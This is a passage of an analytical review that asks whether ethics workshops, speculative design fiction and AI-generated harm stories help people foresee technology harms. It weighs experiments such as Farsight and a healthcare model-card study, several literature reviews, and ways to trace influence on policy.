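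Workshops may have changed products without any public record. Companies seldom explain why they abandoned a feature, and a workshop held early enough may end an idea before anyone outside the team has heard of it. The people who ran the workshops might not know either if the team changed its plans months later. But companies like to publicise evidence that they act responsibly, so they would have reason to report a feature cancelled after an ethics workshop. The lack of even one such report after seven years and 70 workshops should somewhat lower expectations that the workshops change products.

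A proper evaluation of the method would be more useful than a compelling anecdote. In 2023, Lange and colleagues wrote that they were studying its efficacy in other work. The 2026 paper still reports no formal evaluation of outcomes and includes the caveat that facilitators may have judged their own work too favorably.

### Incentives, time and authority

People who can name a harm may have neither a reason nor the power to act on it. Kimberly Do and colleagues interviewed 20 computer science researchers for *"That's Important, but..."* (2023). The researchers generally thought it important to consider unintended consequences but rarely did so. They had no formal process for it, and academia rewards fast progress and publication. Wesley Deng, Solon Barocas and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan (2025) interviewed 25 researchers in industry and worked with them on a template for assessing the harm their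 research might do. A template can supply the missing process, but it does not give anyone more time or the authority to delay a launch.

At Google, facilitators saw teams put meeting immediate deadlines ahead of considering long-term harms. Teams close to a major launch sometimes postponed the workshop. Postponing it largely defeats its purpose, since teams are most tempted to leave out the appeals process when they face a deadline. Holding the workshop months earlier avoids the conflict, but the product may change a good deal before launch.

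Some participants discussed a harm willingly but then passed responsibility to someone else, with remarks such as "that's a policy decision" and "legal would need to weigh in". Such remarks can be evasive, but they can also be correct, since an engineer who thinks payments should continue during an appeal can't rewrite the supplier's contract with the benefits office. A workshop of engineers alone will therefore produce some good ideas that nobody present can carry out. The obvious remedy is to include people with the authority to act on them.

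A participant with authority may also stop others from talking. In one workshop, a senior manager spoke first, used ethical considerations to justify decisions he had already made, and posted his views in the group chat while everyone else was supposed to be thinking alone. Junior staff said almost nothing. Facilitators then collected written answers before anyone spoke and invited junior staff by name to contribute. By the afternoon, they were voicing concerns that challenged the manager's account. His presence had been a problem in the morning, but it meant that someone with authority heard their objections.

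The World Economic Forum proposes judging employees' performance partly against their company's ethical principles. This would give engineers a reason to attend workshops, but perhaps also to write commitments they could easily meet. A team could get a top rating by promising to "review fairness metrics quarterly" without addressing the stopped payments. Lange and colleagues recognise a similar danger in their own method, because commitments that fit easily into a company's planning system may be the ones that disturb it least. Their facilitators also worked for Google, so they could not criticise the company as freely as outsiders.

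Researchers may be missing product changes because of how they study these workshops. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) sorted the aims of 59 papers into five groups: learning what people need and value, helping marginalised groups imagine futures, provoking ethical reflection, anticipating risks, and exploring reactions to a technology before launch. None of these is changing a product, partly because Barnett and colleagues excluded seven papers that asked potential users how to improve particular features. But the list also fits the exercises above, where researchers asked participants what they thought and seldom went back to see what those participants had built.

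### When a warning serves as a blueprint

Speculative work might also change products in ways its makers did not want. The film-makers Kirby describes hoped audiences would desire the technology on screen. Writers of dystopias usually hope for the opposite, but an inventor can copy the device and ignore the plot. Some legal scholars use the term "Gernsback hypothesis", after the magazine editor Hugo Gernsback, for the idea that science fiction helps cause inventions as well as predict them.

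*Black Mirror* is a good test because its episodes are plainly warnings. *What is the future of AI?* (Gupta, 2026) cites research linking the series to patents as a hint of where AI is heading. In research of this kind, investigators compared Twitter reactions to *Black Mirror* with patents on the technologies it had shown, to see whether companies could use the public's response to learn about demand for products that did not exist yet. Most of the technologies drew a significantly different level of attention on Twitter after their episode first aired. For some, the average number of related patents filed per day also changed significantly.

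These results do not show that anyone got an idea from the series. Television writers often choose technologies that are already in the news, so an episode and a run of patents could both follow from the same earlier research. A company that files soon after an episode has probably been working on its invention for some time. Some of the results may also be due to chance, because testing twenty technologies at the usual 5 per cent threshold should produce about one significant result even if television has no effect on patents.

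Patenting a technology also doesn't harm anyone by itself. A company might patent a way to record people's memories and never sell it, or patent a safeguard against the misuse shown in an episode. To show that an inventor had used a warning as a blueprint, researchers would need more direct evidence, such as the inventor's notes or an interview in which the inventor names the episode. Even then, the inventor might have had the same idea later without seeing it.

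Still, patents record what companies did, and most studies of workshops have no comparable evidence. Researchers could use similar records to look for the effect that workshop organisers want, by asking a company for its old requirements documents and checking whether features that caused alarm in a workshop were more likely to change than other features.

The risk that a story will give people ideas for misuse depends on how much of the method it reveals and who sees it. The landlord's review of the benefits assessor is harmless to publish, because nobody can use it to make a tenant's payments stop. If the assessor really does accept the same template every time, the forger's review could show readers how to deceive it, so the team should give that review to its security engineers and keep it off the public website until they have fixed the fault.

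## Controlled experiments on stories and the harms people name

People in a workshop might list much the same harms without the cards, stories or role-play. A few teams have tested this for AI by giving the same task to people who had none of these. Their results mostly support the claim that stories help people think of more kinds of harm, but provide little evidence on whether the additional harms are worth worrying about.

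### Forty-five people and three health products

*Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first released in October 2025) reports one of the most direct tests. The researchers randomly assigned 45 people to three groups of 15. Everyone took a 15-minute tutorial on model cards, which are documents that describe what an AI system is for and how it might go wrong, and then wrote part of a speculative model card for a health product. The card had to include at least two good uses and two bad ones, and state for each use who operates the system, what information it receives, what it does and what happens as a result.

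The no-story group went straight from the tutorial to the model card. The story-only group first read two short AI-written stories about a product, one in which it helps somebody and one in which it does harm. The discussion group also had stories, and spent about 15 minutes in an online discussion where language models played a moderator and two experts, such as a nurse and an AI engineer. The stories were about software that reads stress from video of a face, microphones and sensors that monitor older people with dementia, and an app that estimates the carbohydrates in a photographed meal.

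The researchers made each story by having a language model act out a scene between two characters, including their private thoughts, and then turn the log into a few sentences of prose. In one example, a university therapist called Maya Patel meets a student, Jordan Lee, by video. The software detects Lee's relaxed brow and slight smile and scores her risk of depression at 0.2. Patel trusts the score, skips the questions about suicide and gives advice on managing time, so nobody finds out that Lee has been hiding suicidal thoughts.

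Coders sorted the harms that participants wrote down into 17 categories, such as privacy violations, stereotyping and economic loss.

| | No story | Story only | Story and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms named | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Categories used | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Share in the three commonest categories | 79% | 61% | 43% |
| Length of session | 30–45 minutes | 40–50 minutes | 45–55 minutes |

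The stories changed which harms people named but hardly changed how many. The no-story group mentioned privacy 14 times and damage to health or well-being 20 times, compared with 8 and 11 times in the discussion group. Participants seem to have swapped some common worries for rarer ones, perhaps because most stopped soon after naming the required two bad uses. An organiser who wants a full list should therefore ask some people to name harms before they read anything.

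The abstract is slightly wrong about the no-story group. It states that these participants "focused primarily on privacy and well-being (79.1%)", but privacy and well-being made up only about 55 per cent of their answers. The 79.1 per cent also includes the loss of a service or benefit, as when a patient misses out on treatment because of a wrong result.

### Entropy as a measure of coverage

Counting categories treats one that came up once the same as one that came up twenty times. To take evenness into account, Zhao and colleagues used Shannon entropy,

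H = −Σ p<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> p<sub>i</sub>,

where p<sub>i</sub> is the share of all the harms that fall into category i. If every harm falls into one category, H is 0. It is highest when the harms are spread equally.

Suppose a group discussing the benefits assessor names 16 harms: eight about privacy, four about wrong refusals, two about stopped payments and two about discrimination. The shares are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so H is 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1.75. Raising 2 to the power H gives about 3.4, the number of equally used categories that would have the same entropy. This is less than the four categories the group used because half the harms were about privacy.

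In the experiment, H was 2.329 for the no-story group, 2.927 for the story-only group and 3.701 for the discussion group. These figures correspond to about 5, 7.6 and 13 equally used categories. Reading stories therefore added the equivalent of two to three categories, and the discussion was associated with about five more.

Like any measure of coverage, entropy does not measure how likely or serious the harms are. A group that named 17 absurd harms, one in each category, would get the highest possible score, far above that of a group that correctly concentrated on the main danger. Software that films people's faces and guesses at their mental state probably deserves a lot of complaints about privacy and well-being, so the no-story group may have been right to focus on them. Zhao and colleagues accept much of this. They treat breadth as a sign of how widely people reflected and do not claim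 that every harm is equally plausible.

The score also describes a whole group's answers rather than any one person's thinking, so a group of fifteen people with one worry each could score well if their worries differed. Since the stories covered three products, some of the variety in the answers could come from participants repeating different stories.

The "all 17 harm types" that the discussion group reportedly covered are only the types that somebody in the experiment named. Zhao and colleagues' taxonomy for health AI has 21 types, and nobody named the other four, which include the environmental harm from running the systems.

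### What else might explain the wider spread

The published significance tests don't help much in ruling out chance. Zhao and colleagues used bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the data to see how much a result varies. Their t statistic for the difference between the discussion group and the no-story group has a magnitude of about 686, while anything above about 2 usually counts as significant. A comparison of 30 people can hardly justify a value that large. The test probably treated each random sample as a new observation, in which case drawing more samples would increase the statistic without limit.

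A rough check using the published counts suggests that chance is a poor explanation for the discussion group's result but might explain the story-only group's. If every harm were an independent observation, the discussion group's entropy would be about eight standard errors above the no-story group's, and the story-only group's would be about three and a half above it. But each person wrote four or five harms, and one person's harms tend to resemble each other. On the pessimistic assumption that each person's answers are no more informative than a single harm, the gaps shrink to just under four standard errors and about 1.7.

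Coding errors could matter too. Agreement between the coders was moderate (Cohen's kappa was about 0.45, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). In the discussion group, four categories contained a single harm and three contained two. If the coders had put those ten harms under well-being instead, the group's score would have dropped from 13 equally used categories to about 8, close to the story-only group. The errors would all have to run in one direction, but most of the apparent benefit of the discussion depends on how the coders classified ten harms.

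The discussion group also had the longest sessions, and extra time thinking about a product may be enough to produce more varied answers. The moderator asked ethical questions, and on-screen "what if" prompts were meant to bring out bias, misuse and poor fit with local conditions. Both story groups saw five additional slides presenting storytelling as a way to think about harms. A fairer comparison would give the no-story group a factual article about the product, the same prompts and the same amount of time.

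Some participants may have been repeating what they had just read. The language model that wrote the stories was prompted for unfair or stereotyped predictions, especially about race, gender and social background. People who read the stories without a discussion named stereotyping seven times, compared with twice in the no-story group. They may have learned to look for stereotyping, which is the aim of the exercise, or copied it from the stories. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by marking every harm that had already appeared in the participant's own story or discussion and recalculating the entropy without those harms.

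Zhao and colleagues also ran the study on 150 people simulated by a language model and found the same order: 1.841, 2.208 and 3.159. This mainly shows how a language model responds to material in its prompt, though they call it converging preliminary evidence. The simulated people named no cultural harms in the no-story and story-only conditions, but named 34 in the discussion condition, where the material included a debate about cultural bias. These answers seem to repeat the material, which adds to the suspicion that some of the human participants also repeated what they had read.

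The sample limits the result further. Of the 45 participants, 39 studied computing, data analysis or engineering, and the researchers had screened everyone for an interest in AI ethics or model cards. Nurses or patients might have thought of the rarer harms without a story. They might also have rejected some of those harms, and nobody with clinical experience checked whether the additional harms were plausible.

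### Tools for naming harms, before and since

Buçinca, Pham and colleagues (2023) had already used a language model to write stories about harm. Their tool, AHA! (Anticipating Harms of AI), starts with a description of where an AI system will operate and a list of ways it might misbehave. The tool proposes people whom the system could affect and pairs each person with each misbehaviour. A language model writes a vignette for every pair, and crowd workers and a language model suggest what harm might follow.

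For the benefits assessor, AHA! might pair a landlord with a wrongly refused claim, then with a wrongly approved one. Five kinds of people and four kinds of error would give 20 vignettes, including combinations that a group talking freely would probably skip. This is a systematic way to widen coverage, but the researchers evaluated it by interviewing people who already worked on responsible AI, so it's hard to know what others would gain. Zhang, Skoric and Sileno (2024), in *Automating Fundamental Right Impact Assessment*, complained that the AHA! paper gave little insight into how the system worked internally. They built their own version to help organisations assess effects on fundamental rights after the European Union (EU) adopted its AI Act.

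A stronger test came from *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024), which built on AHA! to make a tool that sits beside the window where someone writes prompts for a language model. The tool shows news reports about related AI failures, along with AI-generated suggestions of possible uses, affected people and harms, which the user can edit. When the team consulted ten Google employees about the design, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually thought about harms while writing prompts.

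In the experiment, 42 people recruited at Google first spent up to ten minutes listing the harms that an email summariser might cause. Next they worked on software for detecting toxic text, using either Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide. The guide combined Microsoft's questions about harm with a list of 20 harm categories. Finally, they listed the harms that an article summariser might cause, this time without help. On average, people who had used Farsight named 2.42 more harms than at the start, those who had used Farsight Lite named 3.00 more, and those who had used the guide named 0.14 fewer.

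This design deals with copying better than the healthcare experiment, because the last product was new and participants could not simply repeat what the tool had suggested for the toxicity detector. The results also suggest that a list of categories is a poor substitute for concrete examples, at least over half an hour. But Farsight mixes real news with invented harms, so its success can't be credited to fiction. Participants also did the final task within minutes of using the tool, so it is unknown whether the effect lasted even until the next day.

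To check quality, Wang and colleagues had seven raters judge the likelihood and severity of 989 harms without knowing which tool had produced them. The average ratings of the harms people named unaided did not change. However, the raters barely agreed with each other, with kappas of 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so a real decline in quality as people named more harms could easily have gone unnoticed. Four of the seven raters were also co-authors of the paper, and Wang and colleagues say they would ideally have used experts in each field or people whom the products might harm.

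Another project in 2024 used stories to judge a remedy rather than to find harms. Its researchers had a language model write scenarios about how generative AI might harm news and media, then rewrite them as if transparency rules from the EU's AI Act were in force. Human raters who compared the versions thought the rules would help with harms to work and well-being but do little about harms to social cohesion and security.

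Rating the rewritten scenarios is a quick way to find out where people doubt a policy, but it doesn't test the policy itself, because the language model determined how well the rules worked in each scenario. If it wrote a scenario in which everyone reads warning labels, the labels would look effective. A regulator could use the ratings to choose which assumptions to check first.

Later work has looked at which stories hold people's attention, including people who are unmotivated. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) observed about 22 hours of meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation. Many of its data scientists treated ethics templates as paperwork. One skipped the section on fairness and filled in only the data sources she needed for her immediate task. Nahar and colleagues point out that earlier evaluations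 of tools such as AHA! and Farsight had not controlled for participants' motivation, and that keen people are more likely to volunteer.

They responded with "sticky stories", which a language model writes to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant to the reader's own product. In one, a company's maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down and traps the one employee who depends on it. Like the imagined Hyperpipe network, the software causes harm by working as intended.

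An experiment compared sticky stories with ordinary AI-written ones among 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special commitment to responsible AI. Those who read sticky stories spent ten times as long identifying harms and named five times as many new harm categories. Both groups read stories, so the difference comes from the kind of story. But time increased by more than the number of categories did, so sticky stories may work mainly by getting people to spend longer on the task. A manager might get some of the same benefit by setting aside an hour for it.

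Evaluators judged 99 per cent of the sticky stories severe and 78 per cent surprising, compared with 68 and 35 per cent of the stories from simpler prompts. Such stories may get a bored engineer to look for a problem, but Tversky and Kahneman's results are a reason not to use them to estimate how likely the problem is.

Some newer tools rely more on real events. *RiskLens* (2026) describes BLIP, which collects and summarises undesirable consequences of technology from online articles, and groups it with Farsight as a system that ties anticipation to documented experience. An incident report establishes that a harm has occurred at least once, which an invented story cannot do, but it does not help with harms that have yet to happen. A team therefore has reason to use both incident reports and invented stories.

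Other tools do part of the imagining for participants. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) prompts a language model to join a brainstorming exercise as a participant, suggest a specific risk in under ten words and label it with one of six categories. Such a tool could make coverage a useless measure, because participants who copied down one suggested risk from every category would get a perfect entropy score without having thought of anything. Researchers who test these tools will need to measure what people can do afterwards without them, as Wang and colleagues did.

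### Experiments inside a simulated future

Researchers can simulate a future technology and watch what people do with it, instead of asking them to name harms. In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, a 2025 article in *Nature*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon propose this as a field of its own and offer it as a way out of the Collingridge dilemma. Researchers randomly assign present-day participants to different versions of a future and measure their attitudes and behaviour. For instance, one group might use an imagined product under a strict rule and another under a lax one.

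The method can reveal harms that none of the participants would think to mention. In games that test cooperation, people cooperated less with benevolent software agents than with other people, because they thought it acceptable to exploit a machine. Other experiments have explored whether lie-detection algorithms make people more willing to accuse each other of lying. Participants in a workshop on lie detectors would probably list false accusations by the software, but they might well miss a change in how often people accuse each other, which researchers can count.

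Suppose the benefits office wanted to know what happens if payments stop during an appeal. Researchers could pay participants for a series of small tasks, have a mock assessor wrongly deduct a tenth of their earnings, and give everyone a complaint form. For a random half, complaining would freeze the rest of their money until the review ended. If far fewer people in that half complained, the office would learn that stopping payments leads people to put up with wrong decisions and makes its error records look better than they should.

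However, losing access to a few pounds for an hour differs from losing access to the rent money for 28 days, and Rahwan and colleagues devote much of their article to such difficulties. Participants may not behave as real users would. The technology may turn out differently from the simulation, or society may change before it arrives. About twenty years ago, surveys asked people how they felt about using nanotechnology to improve their minds, but nanotechnology did not develop in that direction. People became more willing to accept care robots during the COVID-19 pandemic, which no earlier experiment could have taken into account.

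Rahwan and colleagues recommend making the simulation more realistic where possible, so that participants behave more naturally. Their options range from written descriptions through pictures and virtual reality to staged encounters and whole environments. In one experiment, people used an app that supposedly gave recommendations from an AI master chocolatier. In another, they took orders from a robot boss whose decisions and replies came from experimenters watching through cameras. In more expensive simulations, volunteers have lived in isolated habitats built to resemble a base on Mars.

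Making a simulation more realistic does not correct a wrong guess about the technology or the society around it. It can even make matters worse, since a convincing simulation may push participants towards the experimenters' own vision of the future. Rahwan and colleagues propose addressing these problems by choosing topics carefully. They suggest technologies that have at least reached a small-scale prototype, which is level 4 on NASA's technology readiness scale. The effects should also appear quickly enough to measure in an experiment, and should not transform everything else at the same time.

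These rules are sensible, but they exclude many of the harms that people most want to anticipate. Researchers can't observe in a two-hour session what happens to a profession over twenty years, or how a country copes when AI changes most of its institutions at once. For AI, Rahwan and colleagues advise studying narrower applications such as medical triage. That would work well for the benefits office, but less well for someone worried about humans losing control of advanced systems, who would have to find a small part of that problem to study in a laboratory.

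Their main example is their own research on self-driving cars. In surveys published in 2016, people as citizens wanted cars to save as many lives as possible, but as consumers they preferred cars that put passengers first. In the Moral Machine, a later online experiment, people saw pictures of unavoidable crashes and chose whom the car should spare. The researchers varied several features of the victims at once to estimate how much each one mattered. They collected over 40 million decisions from around the world and found differences between cultures.

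The survey revealed a real difficulty, since a carmaker that gives buyers what they want may be building something the public thinks is wrong. The Moral Machine is less useful for anticipating harm, because its designers had already chosen the harm and respondents only decided who should suffer it. Respondents could not answer that the car should have slowed down earlier, or that the company had released it too soon. The forty million answers precisely measure opinion on a fixed question, but they don't extend coverage to any new harms.

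Rahwan and colleagues claim that thanks to science fiction science "we have made much progress" on the ethical regulation of self-driving cars, and that it has informed specific policy recommendations and subsequent legislation. They add that the Moral Machine contributed to a public debate that informs policy.

The evidence they cite is weaker than this suggests. One of the documents is a 2020 report of recommendations whose first author is Bonnefon himself. It is good evidence that a researcher brought his work into a policy report, but not that the recommendations would have been different without the experiments. Another is an article about Germany's 2017 ethics code for automated driving. The Moral Machine's results appeared in *Nature* in 2018, so any published research of this kind that influenced the code must have been the earlier surveys. The authors themselves say that ethicists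 and transport experts were discussing such crashes before any of the surveys began.

Rahwan and colleagues admit that influence is hard to assess, because companies and sometimes policymakers do not reveal how they use behavioural research. But one of these researchers was a lead author of the recommendations, and he may be able to say whether any paragraph changed after the group saw the survey results. An earlier draft would let other people check.

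## What reviews of the published studies show

Most studies of speculative work involve a few dozen people or fewer, so no single study can settle much. Three recent reviews cover many of these studies. The reviews are good guides to how researchers run these exercises and what they hope to learn, but they are much less useful for judging whether the harms people name are real, because none of the reviewers set out to check that.

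### Four ways to run an exercise

In *A Taxonomy of Design Futures Processes for Ethical Reflection on Technologies*, Mauri, Bozzon and Colombo (2026) reviewed studies that used design fiction and related methods to discuss the ethics of a technology. They searched Scopus and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) Digital Library and found 836 records after removing duplicates. Excluding uncited papers left 586. They read 98 of these in full and kept 32 case studies published between 2014 and 2024, including Microsoft's card game Judgment Call.

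The review divides an exercise into five stages. In exploration, people learn about the technology and its setting, for example by interviewing experts. In generation, they make the fiction. In interaction, people read it, handle it or live with it for a while. In reflection, they discuss it. In analysis, researchers pick out ethical issues from the records that participants had not stated directly. Only generation occurs in all 32 studies.

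Design fiction can take four forms. A storyworld is a whole imagined setting without a plot, such as a country where software decides every benefit claim. A scenario follows characters through events in that setting, such as a claimant losing her flat. An artefact is an object from the imagined world, such as a complaint form. A concept is a rough description or sketch of the technology, such as a labelled drawing of that software.

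By looking at which stages each study used and who carried them out, Mauri and colleagues found four types of process.

| Process type | What happens | Who usually names the ethical issues |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-led exploration | Researchers study the setting, make a scenario or artefact, and have participants use or discuss it. | Researchers, from interviews and other records |
| Reflection-driven iteration | Participants research the topic, write or sketch a first fiction, discuss it, and then refine it, often into an object. | Participants |
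| Collaborative generation | Researchers skip the exploration and make a first concept or scenario. Participants extend it or use it to make their own. | Often participants, sometimes researchers |
| Researcher-led | Researchers make a scenario or artefact straight away. Participants encounter it and then discuss it. | Researchers, from what participants said |

The people who make the fiction are often the ones who name the issues. Mauri and colleagues suggest that making it prompts people to think about what the technology would do. The pattern may also reflect how the projects are planned, since an organiser who lets claimants write the story probably also plans to let them draw the conclusions. It is still a reason for caution about the two researcher-led types, where readers learn what worried the participants only through the researchers' interpretation.

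### Whether objects bring out risks

The review's most practical finding is that studies using artefacts mostly identified ethical risks, such as bias or loss of privacy, while studies using scenarios more often explored broader implications, good and bad, or people's values. Mauri and colleagues explain that an object shows only a small part of a possible future and so draws attention to immediate consequences, while a story can include several people and their conflicts. They advise that artefacts "may be particularly suited" to finding concrete risks.

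The strongest version of the finding is that, within the first type, researcher-led exploration, risks came up only in studies where artefacts were the main or only form. The review's text names only four studies of this type. Two of them, one on smart cameras and one on social agents, used artefacts and are on the review's list of studies that identified risks. The other two used scenarios and are not on the list. If the two studies that found risks had been chosen at random from the four, they would both have been artefact studies one time in six.

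The rule holds less well in two of the other types. In the fourth, where researchers start by making the fiction, Mauri and colleagues say only that risks "often" followed an artefact. One study of that type identified risks in playful technology for animals, and Mauri and colleagues give its annotated sketches as their example of a concept. In the other type, collaborative generation, they saw no notable link between form and result.

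Even a strong pattern would not show that objects cause people to notice risks, because researchers choose the form, and those who already suspect a particular danger may prefer to build an object that displays it. The review lists the smart-camera study among those that limited discussion to one or two issues, such as privacy. That study would probably have reported privacy risks even if its researchers had written a story instead.

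The labels are also uncertain. Mauri and colleagues adopted the wording of the original papers, so two studies with the same finding could fall into different groups if one reported "risks of surveillance" and the other "implications for privacy". They also classify three studies in two ways each. For example, they describe Judgment Call as producing values in one passage and ethical implications in another. They also list it among the processes where researchers make the fiction, although the game's players write the fictional reviews.

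Researchers could test the idea by randomly giving people either the complaint form or a short story containing the same facts, then comparing the risks each group names. Until somebody does, an organiser loses little by using an object to look for risks, but should not assume that it will reveal more risks than a story would.

### What the samples leave out

The citation filter removed 250 of the 836 records (30 per cent). The paper is unclear about when this happened. In the table of search terms, the filter is part of the search; in the flow diagram, it comes after the removal of duplicates; and according to the text, the reviewers screened all 836 records. The section on limitations does not mention the filter.

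The filter probably removed more of the recent work, including work on generative AI, because new papers have had less time to collect citations. It could also create or hide a link between artefacts and risks. Suppose 20 studies used artefacts, 20 used scenarios, and half of each group found risks. If other researchers cite every artefact study that found risks but only half of the other studies, the filter leaves 15 artefact studies, of which 67 per cent found risks, and 10 scenario studies, of which 50 per cent did, even though the original groups did not differ. The bias could equally run the other way if people cite artefact studies for their striking photographs, regardless of what the studies found.

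A single citation is a weak requirement, however, and researchers can meet it by citing themselves. A larger problem may be that disappointing workshops never become papers. Cheon, Sher and colleagues (2019), in *I Beg to Differ*, observe that most scholarship on design fiction workshops focuses on their "ostensibly successful outputs". Mauri and colleagues also included only studies in which ethical discussion was a central aim, a result or a step in the analysis. They describe the 32 studies as a record of successful cases. These cases do show that the methods can support ethical discussion, but a sample chosen this way can't show how often an exercise fails.

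Mauri and colleagues discuss other limitations more openly. Most of the papers described their exercises only briefly, so the reviewers had uneven detail. Their search missed projects that dealt with ethics without using the word, and they did not interview the original researchers or look at unpublished work.

### How computing researchers use imagined futures

Barnett and colleagues selected 59 papers from 555 records in the ACM library, covering January 2015 to January 2025. Of the five research aims described earlier, the most common was to learn what people need and value, with 22 papers, while 10 aimed to anticipate threats and risks. The number of papers rose from about two a year between 2015 and 2020 to 15 in 2024. All but one of the 21 papers on AI appeared in 2022 or later.

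Only ten of the 59 papers, about one in six, aimed mainly to anticipate harm, and four of those ten were about AI. But this counts aims rather than results. Five of the 59 are also among the 32 papers that Mauri and colleagues reviewed. Mauri and colleagues list three of the five among studies that identified risks, while Barnett and colleagues put none of them in the group that aimed to anticipate threats. Evidently, researchers who ask people about their needs also hear about risks.

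The two reviews have only five papers in common, even though they cover very similar work. One reason is that Barnett and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for terms such as "speculative design" and "scenario-based", but not for "design fiction". A single review may therefore give an incomplete picture of the field.

Barnett and colleagues also graded how much control participants had. Researchers only consulted participants in 21 papers. Participants could alter what the researchers had made in 13 papers and helped to create the material in 17. They fully owned the process in five, and three papers had no participants. One of the five describes the classroom exercise in which students pitch episodes of *Black Mirror*. The students controlled their stories but not any technology, so a high grade on this scale does not mean that participants had power over a product.

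The third review covers far more papers. *Let's Talk Futures* (Sanchez, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers. Sanchez and colleagues searched 11 conferences, journals and magazines for 2008 to 2023 and found 11,587 papers. They kept the 2,621 that had at least 50 citations or were among the 15 per cent most cited in their year. This filter is much stricter than the one Mauri and colleagues used, but Sanchez and colleagues explain that they wanted influential papers and accept that the sample does not represent all such research.

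Only 205 of the 2,621 papers, or 8 per cent, discussed the future comprehensively. Another 259 mentioned it in passing, like the paper whose last sentence imagines everyone carrying its new device every day. The reviewers excluded the remaining 2,157. These counts suggest that the field has little interest in what will happen when people use the new things it constantly designs.

None of these reviews reports how often researchers checked an imagined harm against later events. Barnett and colleagues recorded who evaluated the scenarios, meaning who read and judged them, but didn't count studies that compared scenarios with later events or followed up their recommendations. Sanchez and colleagues coded the 205 papers for the kind of future they sought, their openness to uncertainty, the factors they considered besides technology, and the beliefs behind the vision, but not for whether the vision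 came true. Drawing on earlier work, they add that researchers seldom examine whether far-future scenarios are plausible and tend to skip the steps that would lead to them.

Mauri and colleagues based their five stages on what the 32 papers described, and the last stage is the researchers' analysis. If many of the papers had included a follow-up a year later, Mauri and colleagues would probably have needed a sixth stage. Some teams may have published follow-ups separately, and a review of single papers would miss those.

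### Judging a fiction by its own aims

Sterling has said that most design fiction is very bad. In *Evaluating Design Fiction*, Baumer, Blythe and Tanenbaum (2020) ask how its quality can be judged. They invent five reviewers, all self-rated experts, who assess the same imaginary paper. The reviewers' verdicts range from definite rejection to definite acceptance. One doubts that the paper would provoke anybody, since engineers would ignore it. Another wants prototypes of the most plausible ideas, and a third asks why nobody took the designs back to the participants.

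Baumer and colleagues argue that the reviewers disagree because they expect different kinds of knowledge. A design fiction can be social criticism, a story, a studio exercise, a way to study users, a scenario for designers or a thought experiment, and each has its own standards. Baumer and colleagues say critics should judge a literary design fiction by whether it reveals hidden assumptions and thoroughly explores the consequences of the imagined design. Requiring it to be true, plausible or even realistic would, they say, be a mistake, like rejecting a small interview study because its results were not statistically significant.

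If designers can choose the standard for judging a project after seeing the result, they can always avoid calling it a failure. For example, the organisers of a workshop that finds no new harms can call it a provocation, or a thought experiment if it provokes nobody. Baumer and colleagues deny that "anything goes" and agree that the field needs conventions, but they decline to give fixed criteria and do not say when designers must declare their aim.

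The principle is quite demanding if designers state the aim beforehand. The complaint form could fail in a different way for each claim its designer might make.

| What the designer says the form does | What would count as failure |
|---|---|
| Exposes a conflict between two of the office's rules | The rules do not conflict. |
| Reveals what claimants worry about | Claimants say the researchers have misrepresented them, or say nothing that informs anyone. |
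| Guides the people building the assessor | They can't tell from it what to change. |
| Warns that claimants will go without rent money | The office adopts the rules, and claimants keep their money. |

Baumer and colleagues do not offer a standard for the last row. They remark that nobody would want to build a bridge based on a story about one. But if the kind of knowledge claimed should determine the test, then claims to foresee harm have to be tested against what happens. Their argument exempts designers from that test only if they make more modest claims and do not also want credit for a warning.

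Ringfort-Felner (2026), in *Speculative Design in HCI*, reports a review of 63 works of theory and method that identified nine qualities every good speculation should have: it should be fictional, critical, socio-political, experienceable, thought-provoking, grounded, participative, reflected and playful. The list does not include accuracy. "Grounded" comes closest, but a fiction can start from sound research and still be wrong. The thesis also describes 18 months of work with a car company, where fictions that closely resembled existing products uncovered fewer assumptions than more provocative ones. This is some evidence that provocation is useful, though it comes from one company.

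Hu (2026), in *Speculating for Epiplexity*, objects that the nine qualities can conflict and that nobody has explained which should win. Hu proposes to judge a fiction by what people with limited time can learn from it, and borrows an equation from information theory:

L<sub>t</sub>(X) = S<sub>t</sub>(X) + H<sub>t</sub>(X).

Here L is the length of the best description of some data X that an observer can find within a time limit t. S is the part that describes learnable patterns, which Hu calls epiplexity, and H is the part that describes what still looks like noise. On the complaint form, the lesson that stopping payments would discourage complaints counts toward S, and the office's logo counts toward H. Hu turns the idea into a questionnaire designers can use to assess their own work.

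The distinction is helpful, but a lesson can be clear, reusable and false. A form that taught officials that claimants never complain would score well if they remembered that lesson and applied it elsewhere. Hu borrows the science-fiction writer Frederik Pohl's remark that a good story should predict the traffic jam and not just the car, and treats the traffic jam as the learnable part. We find that lesson impressive largely because cars do cause traffic jams.

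Hu also cites Joseph Lindley and a colleague, who wrote that the ultimate success for speculative design is "to disappear completely", because its insights have become ordinary thinking. By that standard, the complaint form would succeed if every benefits office kept paying claimants during appeals and nobody remembered why. But a form that everyone ignored would also disappear. To tell success from neglect, someone would have to find an official who had read the form and ask what the draft rules said beforehand.

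## Whether speculative artefacts have changed policy

An official who compares draft rules from before and after she saw the complaint form is doing a simple kind of process tracing, which tests a causal claim about one case by asking what records should exist if the claim were true. Historians and political scientists use it where nobody can run an experiment. If the form led the benefits office to keep paying claimants during appeals, that clause should be absent from drafts written before officials saw the form and present in later ones. Minutes or emails should probably mention the form too.

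Four questions cover most of what a researcher would want to know:

1. Did the people who made the decision see the artefact first?
2. Do records from the time mention it?
3. Did the content of the decision change in a way the artefact would explain?
4. Would the decision have come anyway?

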